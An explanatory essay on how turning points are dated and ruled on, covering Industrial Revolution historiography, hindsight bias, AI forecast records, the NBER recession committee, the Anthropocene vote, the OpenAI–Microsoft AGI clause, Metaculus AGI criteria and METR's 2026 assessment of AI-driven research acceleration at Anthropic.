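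Berg and Hudson also pointed out that Crafts himself had looked for a lasting rise in the trend of industrial growth in seven European countries and found one only in Britain and Hungary. He found none in Germany or Russia, although it is widely accepted that both industrialised quickly. Either the figures were poor or a rising growth rate was the wrong sign to look for. Berg and Hudson preferred other signs of a revolution, including the greater use of women's and children's labour, regional specialisation and rapid population growth.

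Peter Temin raised a different objection in 1997. He argued that if only cotton and iron had become much more productive, Britain should have specialised in exporting them and imported other manufactures. Instead, it exported many other manufactures too, including pottery and soap. Crafts and Harley answered with a trade model in which a country with a fast-growing population and limited farmland has to import food, and exports many kinds of manufactured goods to pay for it. Britain's exports were therefore compatible with slow progress in most industries, though this does not prove that progress was slow.

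Historians now generally accept that British economic growth accelerated gradually during the Industrial Revolution, as Crafts wrote in 2021. A 2013 revision by Stephen Broadberry and colleagues raised the growth estimates only slightly. Nobody disputes that Britain had the world's most productive economy by 1850, or that cotton and iron changed much faster than most trades. It is less certain how well the estimates cover services and small workshops.

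Historians have not agreed on where or when the Industrial Revolution happened. Komlos prefers to see it as a process that spread across Europe, though he quotes François Crouzet's view that a few small districts of England made it. Some historians have found "industrial revolutions" in the thirteenth and sixteenth centuries. If the test is growth in income per head that stays above 2% a year, the revolution did not begin until after 1945. But patent numbers favour the traditional date, because their growth rose from about 0.5% a year to 3.6% a year after 1757.

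Much of the remaining disagreement would fail Chalmers's test for a factual dispute, which is whether people still disagree once the contested word is removed. Without the word "revolution", Cameron and Crafts would have little left to argue about, but Berg and Hudson would still disagree with Crafts about how fast services grew. Riello and O'Brien doubt that a consensus can now emerge, and expect the name to survive because it is old and convenient.

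Some established names are less secure. The historian Steven Shapin opened *The Scientific Revolution* (1996) by denying that there had been any such thing. He accepted that Galileo and Newton had done their work, but doubted that the varied ways in which people studied nature in the seventeenth century added up to a single event. Kuukkanen lists the Scientific Revolution among the colligations that historians adopted and often later gave up.

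### Hindsight and dated predictions

A record of what people expected is even easier to lose than a record of what happened, because learning the outcome changes how people remember their expectations, an effect psychologists call hindsight bias. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) reports three experiments on it.

The essay *Hindsight bias* describes the basic design. Students read about an unfamiliar event, such as a conflict between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814. The possible outcomes in that case were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, and a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. Four groups were each told that a different outcome had happened, and a fifth was told nothing about the outcome. All five groups then estimated how probable each outcome had been, given the account.

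People who had been told that an outcome occurred gave it a higher probability than people who had not. At least three of the four groups had received false information, so the effect could not be due to some outcomes being easier to foresee. Hearing the outcome also changed which facts in the account people thought were relevant. Baruch Fischhoff called the tendency to see reported outcomes as having been relatively inevitable "creeping determinism", a term that PSNet's *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2005) highlights in its summary. In the other two experiments, people who knew the outcome overestimated how much they would have known without it and how much other people had known.

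Later evidence on hindsight bias is mixed. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three attempts to replicate the 1975 paper. One, with 890 participants, succeeded, and the other two failed. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people gave the actual outcome a probability of 61% when judging with hindsight and 50% when told to judge as if they didn't know the outcome. This is evidence for the bias but suggests that people can sometimes correct for it. *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* found that outcomes seemed less foreseeable and less inevitable afterwards, the reverse of the usual effect. But participants still remembered their earlier expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been.

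Misremembering one's own past expectations is the error of memory that matters most for a historical record. If AI has transformed the economy by 2040, many people may sincerely but wrongly remember having expected it, and if it has not, many may wrongly remember having been sceptical. A written prediction with a date, a number and a deadline does not change with its author's memory. Later historians can also use it to see which outcomes seemed possible at the time, including those that never happened.

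### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd used dated predictions to check how well people had foreseen the previous 18 months of AI progress (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies had mostly been too optimistic, though not by much, since what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

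| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath | Todd, in August 2025: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
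| AI solves an open mathematical problem comparable to the Millennium Prize problems | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most and still gave AI only a 7% chance of solving such a mathematical problem by the end of 2027. One reason his forecasts were too low was that progress had sped up in 2024 and nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the faster one, but the faster one continued. He and most other forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. The claim that almost everyone underestimated AI is therefore fair for forecasts of test scores and revenue, but not for those of the wider economy.

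It also depends on whose forecasts are in the sample. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examines predictions that 421 people, many of them working in AI, made for the end of 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They predicted 62% on a cybersecurity test, where the result was 82%, and 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, where the result was 81%. Their largest error was on AI companies' revenue, which was almost twice what they expected. The group was hardly typical of the public, since half of them thought that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

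AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that collects prominent predictions, gives nearly the opposite impression from Todd's. By August 2026, it had settled five predictions and counted four as misses, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. All four predicted faster progress than occurred. The site deliberately tracks the "loudest" predictions, and cautious forecasts seldom make headlines. The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions, falls in between, with 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 forecasts since 2018.

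Even a fixed set of predictions can produce several scores. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, described AI taking over AI research during 2027 and made many checkable numerical predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. That figure is an average across categories of prediction. The average across individual predictions was 75%, and their median was 84%. By July, more data had raised the main estimate to about 75%. Revenue, however, was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's figure at around $65 billion.

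Dated predictions establish what the forecasters expected. But describing the period as one of hype or complacency is a colligation, meaning that it groups many separate events under one concept, and people who choose different forecasts or weight them differently can still disagree about it.

### What future historians of AI will have to work from

Crafts and Harley could correct earlier estimates because records from the eighteenth century had survived. Historians may never agree on how much small workshops grew where those workshops left no records. Historians of AI will have far more text than historians of the cotton industry, but they could still lack the most important evidence.

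Some of the evidence historians would need is confidential. They would want to know how many experiments a company ran, how long each took and which parts of the work AI did, to find out whether AI sped up its own development. The US State Department's cables from the 1970s became available to researchers after a few decades, but AI companies generally have no duty to open their files, and may delete them or go out of business. Outside reviewers who see such material may have to redact it, as METR has done. A company could deposit its records in an archive on condition that nobody opens them for thirty years, as politicians often do with private papers. If governments required companies to report the length of each round of AI improvement, as Ord suggests, they could also keep those reports for historians.

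Old models are another kind of evidence. Historians can run tests on a surviving model that nobody thought of in 2026, whereas a benchmark score only records how a model once performed. Companies regularly withdraw models from service, and once the owner of a closed model deletes it, nobody can test it again. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights (the numbers that training produces) of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. That protects them from routine deletion but not from the company's failure. Anyone can keep a copy of a model whose weights are public. Historians will also need each model's harness, the software around it, because GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness.

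Old models also help connect old measures to new ones. When models saturate a benchmark, researchers move to a harder one, and the record is continuous only if some models have scores on both. If nobody can run the old models by the time the new test appears, the record has a gap. Companies can also drop their own categories. The survey that Epoch AI examined asked whether OpenAI would raise its risk rating for persuasion from medium to high. The median forecast was 40%, but OpenAI removed the category in April 2025, so the question never had an answer. OpenAI could have avoided this by publishing a final result under the old definition before dropping it.

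Web pages can change without notice, as OpenAI's launch page for Astra did, so it is safer to cite an archived copy. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) links to an archived copy beside each news story. The date of the copy matters. Todd's review links to an archived version of the article he published in March 2025, but the archive made that copy in February 2026, so on its own it cannot prove what the article contained eleven months earlier. Forecasters can avoid this problem by archiving their predictions on the day they publish them.

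Machine-written text makes it harder to learn from written records what people thought, a problem that historians of the Industrial Revolution did not face. Travellers' accounts of industrial Britain were often shallow, but each showed what its writer had noticed. A blog post that a model drafted in 2026 may reveal little about what the person who posted it noticed or believed, and a thousand similar posts may not represent a thousand independent opinions. The programmer John Graham-Cumming runs a website that lists collections of text from before AI-written material became common, including an old copy of Wikipedia. He named it after low-background steel, which manufacturers made before nuclear tests contaminated the air. Such collections preserve a sample of human writing for comparison, but they are too old to show what people thought of AI in 2026. Historians may learn more about those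 opinions from repeated surveys, such as the Forecasting Research Institute's, in which a known group of people answer the same questions on recorded dates.

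## Settling the question by committee, contract or published criteria

Historians can disagree about the Industrial Revolution for a century with little harm, but people who compile statistics, share out profits or settle bets need an answer sooner. They often get one by agreeing in advance on who will decide or what test to use.

Such a decision can be a finding or a ruling. A doctor reading an X-ray makes a finding, because the bone is broken or whole whatever the doctor writes. A ruling makes something so for a particular purpose, and philosophers call such rulings constitutive. For example, a football referee changes the score of a match by awarding a goal. At the 2010 World Cup, a shot by England's Frank Lampard bounced well behind Germany's goal line, but the referee missed it and awarded nothing. Television replays soon showed his mistake, but England still had one goal instead of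 two, and went on to lose 4–1.

A ruling can remain in force even if the finding behind it is false. An expert panel could rule that a contract's definition of AGI has been met, which would stop a payment without making any model more capable.

### The committee that dates recessions

In the United States, a committee of economists at the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit organisation, decides when recessions began and ended. NBER's *Business Cycle Dating Procedure* defines a recession as a significant decline in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. The committee expects some degree of depth, spread and duration, but an extreme value of one can make up for a weak value of another. It counted the 2020 recession, which lasted only two months, because the fall in activity was so deep and widespread.

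The committee mainly follows six monthly series, including employment, income, consumer spending and industrial production, and has no fixed rule for weighting them. A formula would be hard to write because the series turn at different times. Robert Hall, who chaired the committee for its first 46 years, considered this the basic problem of dating a cycle. Hall explains in *The business cycle dating process* that the committee dated the 1990 peak to July, when real income peaked, although not every series turned then.

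Journalists often use a simpler rule, that two consecutive quarters of falling GDP make a recession. The committee rejects this rule, partly because two tiny falls would satisfy it and partly because GDP is only one measure of economic activity. The 2001 recession did not include two consecutive quarters of decline.

"The economy peaked in December 2007" is a narrative sentence in Danto's sense, because a month is a peak only if a decline follows. The committee has to wait for the decline before it can date the peak, and it waits longer still before announcing the date. This table combines the dates and delays that NBER publishes for every recession since the committee's creation in 1978.

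| Recession, from peak to trough | Length in months | Months from peak to its announcement | Months from trough to its announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July 1980 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| July 1981–November 1982 | 16 | 6 | 8 |
| July 1990–March 1991 | 8 | 9 | 21 |
| March–November 2001 | 8 | 8 | 20 |
| December 2007–June 2009 | 18 | 12 | 15 |
| February–April 2020 | 2 | 4 | 15 |

The recessions of 1990–91 and 2020 were already over when the committee announced that they had started, and the one in 2001 was in its last month. The committee has taken an average of 7 months to announce the start of a recession and 15 to announce the end. An upturn that soon fades may belong to the same recession, so the committee has to see how strong the upturn is and how long it lasts before announcing an end. On 8 July 1981 it announced that a recession had ended a year earlier, and it later dated the next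 peak in economic activity to July 1981.

The committee says it waits to avoid any doubt that a peak or trough exists, and to give statisticians time to revise their first estimates. A year's delay matters little to an economist studying how recessions affect wages, but policymakers had to respond sooner. In the first eleven months of 2008, before the committee announced the December 2007 peak, Congress sent out tax rebates and the Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate from 4.25% to 1%. Both had to act on forecasts and unrevised data, and accept some risk of a false alarm.

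The committee treats its dates as findings. It has not changed one since 1978 but would if it concluded that a date was wrong, whereas the decision not to count Lampard's goal is final. However, the definition behind the dates is a convention. The committee defines a recession as a period when activity is falling, so the recession ended in June 2009, when activity began to rise. Employment did not pass its earlier peak until May 2014. Someone who was out of work in 2011 and said that the recession was still going on was using the word to mean a period of low activity. Monthly Review's *Recessions and Human Misery* (2012) accepts that the committee's dates mark the highs and lows of business activity, and that economists benefit from all using the same dates, but argues that anyone studying the misery recessions cause may need different ones.

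The committee gained its authority because people used its dates. The Department of Commerce began printing the bureau's dates in 1961 without endorsing them, and the government has never published a competing list.

### The vote on the Anthropocene

In the early 2000s the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen proposed that people had altered the planet so much that the Holocene, the epoch that began 11,700 years ago after the last glaciation, was over. He called the new interval the Anthropocene. According to *The Anthropocene* (2024), a statement by the International Union of Geological Sciences (IUGS), a working group began to examine the evidence in 2009. Its task was unusual because geologists normally define intervals of time long after they have ended.

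A new epoch needs a boundary that geologists can find all over the world. They usually define it with a "golden spike", a reference point in a layer at one site, which they can match to layers of the same age elsewhere. The working group chose Crawford Lake in Canada, where plutonium from nuclear bomb tests appears in mud laid down from about 1950. IBB-CSIC (2024), a botanical institute in Barcelona, notes that the proposed reference section lay in the top 10 to 15 centimetres of sediment.

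The proposal first had to pass the Subcommission on Quaternary Stratigraphy, the body responsible for the most recent part of the geological time scale. Approval required 60% of the vote, but in March 2024 only 4 of the 18 members voted in favour, while 12 voted against and 2 abstained.

A member could vote no without doubting that people had changed the planet, because the proposal combined several claims:

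- People have left lasting marks in sediments around the world.
- Those marks are best divided from what came before by a single boundary at about 1950.
- The time scale needs a new epoch, of the same rank as the Holocene, to represent them.

A member who accepted only the first claim had to vote against the proposal, as did a member who accepted the first two but thought seventy years was too short for an epoch. So the 12 to 4 vote does not show how many members held each view. In a joint statement, the International Union of Geological Sciences and its International Commission on Stratigraphy approved the rejection but added that people would go on using the term.

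Some geologists, including Phil Gibbard, who had proposed the working group, preferred to call the Anthropocene an event, which needs no golden spike or single starting date. The Great Oxidation Event, in which oxygen built up in the atmosphere more than two billion years ago, took many millions of years. An Anthropocene event could start at different times in different places and include early farming and forest clearance. An epoch starting in about 1950 would instead leave the whole Industrial Revolution in the Holocene. Supporters of the epoch could accept the same measurements as their opponents and reply that the changes since 1950 were exceptionally sudden and left a worldwide signal, which a vaguer label would hide.

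The dispute over procedure was fiercer. In a press statement that Clifford (2024) reproduces, Jan Zalasiewicz, who chaired the subcommission, and Martin Head, a vice-chair, objected to the "alleged" vote. Climate & Capitalism's *'Grave violation'* (2024) reports that they said the vote had broken the commission's statutes and asked the union to begin annulling it. The vote count was less contentious. Kim Cohen of Utrecht University, who had voted for the epoch, described "a minority of yeses to a majority of nos" in ABC 17 News' *Proposal to mark a new chapter in Earth's history rejected, scientists say*. On 20 March the union upheld the vote. There was no appeal, and Climate & Capitalism's *IUGS Statement* (2024) reports that Zalasiewicz was resigning as chair.

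The union's decision settled what the official time scale contains, but some critics had wanted it to settle more. In the University of Vienna's *Statement on the IUGS Anthropocene Decision*, researchers complain of missing scientific counter-arguments and procedural irregularities, which are reasonable grounds for challenging a ruling. They also accuse the leading geological bodies of negating the evidence for human impacts on the Earth. This accusation treats the refusal to add an epoch as a finding that the impacts are small, which the voters had not made. The critics did have reason to worry, since a headline saying that geologists had rejected the Anthropocene could easily lead the public to think the impacts are small.

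### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A declaration of AGI could have changed who owned valuable technology, whereas nobody's income depended directly on whether the Holocene had ended. When Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. Willison (2026) explains in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that, under the arrangement, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end once AGI existed.

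OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economically valuable work was too loose to decide when Microsoft's rights under the contract ended. The $100 billion profit test that the press reported in 2024 was much more precise. It made some sense for the contract because the sum was about the maximum that OpenAI's earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to receive. For the purposes of the contract, AGI would arrive when OpenAI's systems could earn them that much. The Decoder noted that OpenAI was losing money and did not expect an annual profit until 2029, so the test seemed likely to protect Microsoft for years.

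The choice of judge was still a problem. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, which might have let it end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI. They changed the terms again in April 2026. The table is based on OpenAI's announcements (OpenAI, 2025, 2026).

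| | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | through 2030, up to a total cap |
| Microsoft may use OpenAI's models and products | through 2032, including models made after AGI | through 2032 |
| Microsoft's rights are exclusive | until AGI | no |
| Microsoft may use OpenAI's confidential research methods | until the panel verifies AGI or through 2030, whichever comes first | not covered in the announcement |

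Under the October terms, a verified declaration would have ended OpenAI's payments and Microsoft's access to its research methods. The companies had already lowered the stakes by letting Microsoft keep the models and products either way, but a verified declaration would still have benefited OpenAI at Microsoft's expense.

The panel took the final decision away from a company with an interest in the outcome, but it did not make the meaning of "AGI" any clearer. OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would sit on the panel or what test they would apply. Honest experts could agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whom to compare it with, as Chen and colleagues did with Todd in 2026. A panel can settle such a disagreement by majority vote, but the losing company might reasonably feel that it lost only because of how the panel defined "AGI".

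In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved had not changed. Two months later they made the revenue share "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded from this that the AGI clause was dead.

The revision came about four months before the public claims that AGI had arrived. In September Greg Brockman said, "For me personally, I do think we're there," according to the AGI Society. Under the earlier October terms, a formal declaration that AGI had arrived would have sent the question to the panel. Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), a Chinese commentary on the September claims, points out that the two companies no longer had to settle what AGI was.

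In April, the companies removed the need to agree about AGI by using a fixed date, the end of 2030, which both can verify. The drawback is that a fixed date does not respond to events. OpenAI will owe the same percentage, up to the cap, whether AI transforms the economy in 2028 or stops improving.

### Forecasting questions written years ahead

People who run forecasting sites have to decide in advance what will count as AGI, and then apply their criteria to systems they did not foresee. Metaculus, one of the best-known sites, opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) in January of that year. To count, a single system has to meet four criteria. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports a March 2026 tally by Ethan Mollick, a business professor who studies AI, based on a post by Stefan Schubert.

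| Criterion | First met by, according to the tally |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a contest for chatbots | GPT-4.5 |
| Do well on Winograd schemas, sentences in which common sense is needed to tell what a pronoun refers to | GPT-3 |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, from images of the pages | GPT-4 |
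| Learn the 1984 game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of play | No system yet |

The wording of the criteria complicates the tally, which suggests that an old video game was the only test AI still had to pass to count as weak AGI.

The first difficulty is that the Loebner Prize no longer takes place. The last contest was in 2019, and nobody ever won the silver medal. Metaculus resolved a separate question about the medal, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* (2021), as "Ambiguous". For the AGI question, Metaculus' administrators had to say what kind of test would have won a medal. They interpreted it as an adversarial test with judges who know something about the weaknesses of AI systems.

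The evidence for GPT-4.5 comes from a different test. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, interrogators talked to a person and a machine and chose which was the person. When researchers told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it 73% of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real person. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time, so they were not guessing. GPT-4.5 clearly passed this test, but the interrogators were not specialists in catching machines. An expert could ask how to make an illegal drug and recognise a chatbot by its refusal, so a model could fail the stricter test because of its safety training, however intelligent it was.

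The tally also credits three models, although the question calls for one unified system. Newer models can probably do everything in the first three rows, so this should be easy to fix. The requirement mattered more for earlier systems. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* says the question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3 and Agent57 appeared. Agent57, a DeepMind program, could play *Montezuma's Revenge*, but it had learned from far more than 100 hours of play and could not answer a question about a pronoun.

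GPT-5.6 Sol finished a Pokémon game in 2026, so *Montezuma's Revenge* may well be within reach of current models. Somebody would still have to run the test under the right conditions and publish the result. A language model's training data may also include a walkthrough of the game, and it is unclear whether such a model would count as learning the game in less than 100 hours.

In June 2025 the median forecast was that a system would meet the criteria by February 2027. In the second half of 2026, Metaculus still listed the question as open, and the median had slipped seven months to September 2027, even though AI had become far more capable in the meantime. By then, forecasters were probably predicting in part how the administrators would interpret the criteria and whether anyone would bother to test a model on an Atari game, so it would be a mistake to read the date as a forecast of general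 intelligence.

A system that wasn't general could also have met the criteria. Critics pointed out early on that an exam, a set of pronoun puzzles and one game are narrow tasks that a developer could train a system to do. Metaculus has a second question with harder criteria. On the forecasting site Manifold, traders in the market *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put the chance that those criteria are also too easy at 76%. Very few people took part, and the market's creator will settle it by deciding whether the system that meets the criteria feels like AGI.

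Other questions avoid technical criteria by relying on what people say. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* depended on agreement among "industry experts", and one trader refused to bet further on those terms because such experts are biased. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, one market will pay out if OpenAI or an official representative announces by the end of 2026 that it has created AGI, according to the rules shown by Struct. An announcement is much easier to check than the existence of AGI. Metaculus easily resolved a similar question, on whether OpenAI would claim that GPT-5 was AGI, as no. But even this approach has borderline cases, such as Brockman's statement, because he is an official representative of OpenAI but qualified what he said with "for me personally".

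Every forecasting site needs a way to handle such cases. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* notes that they are bound to come up when there are thousands of markets a month. At Kalshi, another betting site, a staff member with good judgement decides. Polymarket sends disputes to a vote among holders of a cryptocurrency token, who may have bets of their own on the result.

### Why people accept some rulings

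Criteria fixed in advance make it harder to change the standard once the answer is known. Forrester, a research and consulting firm, declared in September 2026 that AI had met the criteria for AGI it wrote down in August 2025, so nobody can accuse it of inventing a test to suit GPT-6 Astra. But a published standard settles a dispute only among people who accepted it beforehand. Gary Marcus never agreed to be bound by Forrester's criteria, and Forrester never agreed to be bound by his bet with Miles Brundage.

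Exact criteria also matter less than they seem to. The recession committee has a definition but no formula, and most economists use its dates. Metaculus had criteria much closer to a formula, and had to reinterpret them when a chatbot contest closed. The committee can deal with an unforeseen case, such as a two-month recession, because people trust it to apply the definition according to its purpose. It earned some of that trust by announcing dates late enough that it has never had to withdraw one.

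When a ruling has a narrow purpose, the losing side has less to give up. Supporters of the Anthropocene failed to get it added to the geological time scale, but they could keep their measurements, their arguments and the word. The ruling caused so much anger because many people on both sides treated it as a verdict on what humanity had done to the Earth. A panel that declared AGI for one contract would have had the same trouble, since newspapers would have reported that AGI had arrived without mentioning the contract.

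The hardest part is finding judges with no stake in the answer. The recession committee's members can understand the economy without having a large financial stake in it, but many of the people who know most about the newest AI models work for the companies that make them or own shares in those companies. An independent panel would know less without these people, but including them would expose it to the trader's complaint about industry experts. The problem is most acute when a company sets a safety threshold for its own models, because it writes the criterion, holds the evidence and announces the result.

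## Whether AI research passed Anthropic's acceleration threshold in 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, publishes rules for handling the risks of its own models, called the Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy contains a threshold for how far AI has sped up AI research. Anthropic wrote the threshold and held nearly all the evidence on whether it had been passed, but let outside reviewers examine much of that evidence. In November 2026, the company, the reviewers and other well-informed people still disagreed about whether AI research had passed the threshold.

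### What the threshold requires

The version of the policy that took effect in July 2026 refers to "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises it as two conditions:

- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research and development (R&D).
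- This is plausibly due to AI automating that work, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A factor of two is far more definite than "the singularity". But anyone applying it still has to choose a baseline period for the old rate, a measure of overall capabilities, and what evidence would make AI a plausible cause.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls this an "early warning threshold". METR, a research organisation, judged that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed it by then but posed a low risk of catastrophe, so the threshold can be crossed while the present danger is low. Crossing it also does not require AI to do research alone, since people who work twice as productively with AI could produce some of the same acceleration.

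### A weak argument for a sound conclusion

Anthropic and METR had already disagreed about evidence of this kind. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating R&D. METR reviewed the argument in May and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

Much of METR's criticism concerned a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the coarse answer choices and the framing of the questions, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility, which the July threshold covers, that AI could speed up research a great deal before automating it fully.

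METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. By May, its own tests had indicated that Opus 4.6 could not automate R&D in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model doing so. The lack of public reports is some evidence about a model that the public can use, but not about models that only Anthropic's employees have tried, which became the main issue later in the year. The February report also relied on internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out, so outsiders could check only part of it.

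### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic then reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day into the company's software in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic added that the figure was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

In July Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster the researchers had become. He gave this as his own opinion and noted that others at METR disagreed. His simplest model is the Cobb–Douglas function, which economists use when a product needs more than one input:

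U = M^β

Here U is the factor by which a researcher's total output rises, M is the factor by which code output rises, and β is the share of working time spent coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that AI helps only with coding.

Kwa found that the answer hardly depends on whether extra code can make up for a lack of other work, such as planning experiments, provided researchers divide their time sensibly. If code is a poor substitute, they will cut back on coding once it becomes fast, so they can reach eight times the output only if AI has made each hour of coding enormously more productive. A much smaller gain per hour is enough if code is a good substitute, because they will then spend most of their day on it.

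| How well code substitutes for other work (elasticity) | Code per hour of coding, compared with before AI | Share of time now spent coding | Rise in researcher's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly (0.5) | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately (1) | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well (2) | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

The quality of the code matters more. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's figure by a middle value of 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real output. If AI also helps less with the most important code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08. Researchers may also be producing code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand, or coding more because AI has made it fun. Kwa thought only very large effects of this kind would bring the answer below 2, and settled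 on about 2.5.

In April, however, Anthropic had said that AI's effect was "well short of" doubling the overall pace of its progress. Kwa explained that the two claims concern different quantities. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster programming doesn't increase. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had suggested that the pace of R&D is roughly proportional to researchers' speed raised to the power of 0.55. On that formula, researchers who are 2.83 times as productive speed up R&D by a factor of 1.77, and they would need to be about 3.5 times as productive to double its pace. Kwa's lower range, which allows for wordier code, gives a factor of 1.4 or 1.5. The merged code is good evidence that work at Anthropic changed a great deal, but estimating the pace of AI progress from it requires too many assumptions to establish whether that pace had doubled.

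### What METR found inside the company

METR examined the question much more closely between 12 August and 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic's employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, but could not try the unreleased models itself.

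The reviewers could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic considered this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

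A factor of 1.97 is below the threshold of 2, but nobody could measure the pace of research finely enough to tell the two numbers apart, so the exact threshold made an unimportant difference look decisive. METR thought that "roughly two" would have been more informative. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

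METR published its own estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The public part of the evidence centred on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast this composite score had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose between March 2024 and October 2025. It dated some unreleased models by the day most employees could first use them, because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it.

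| Basis of the estimate | New pace as a multiple of the old |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement, using all the evidence it saw | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. The wider range in the second row comes largely from different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and METR found that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Chess ratings have the same problem of scale. If the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than assumed in the index, recent models have progressed more than their scores show.

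The internal models made a lasting change of pace easier to believe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump, when Anthropic produced Mythos, in an otherwise unchanged trend. Adding the newer internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that interpretation hard to defend. Todd had said that further models would help to show whether the jump was temporary. By the autumn, Anthropic had some of those models, but outsiders couldn't see them.

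### How METR inferred the cause

After considering what else could have changed, METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%. It used Anthropic's data to confidently rule out the obvious alternative, faster growth in the computing power used for training. It thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part when progress first sped up in late 2025.

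The interviews suggested how AI might have helped. One researcher said that programming an idea used to take a day or two, which put people off some experiments, and that they now tried far more. But another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

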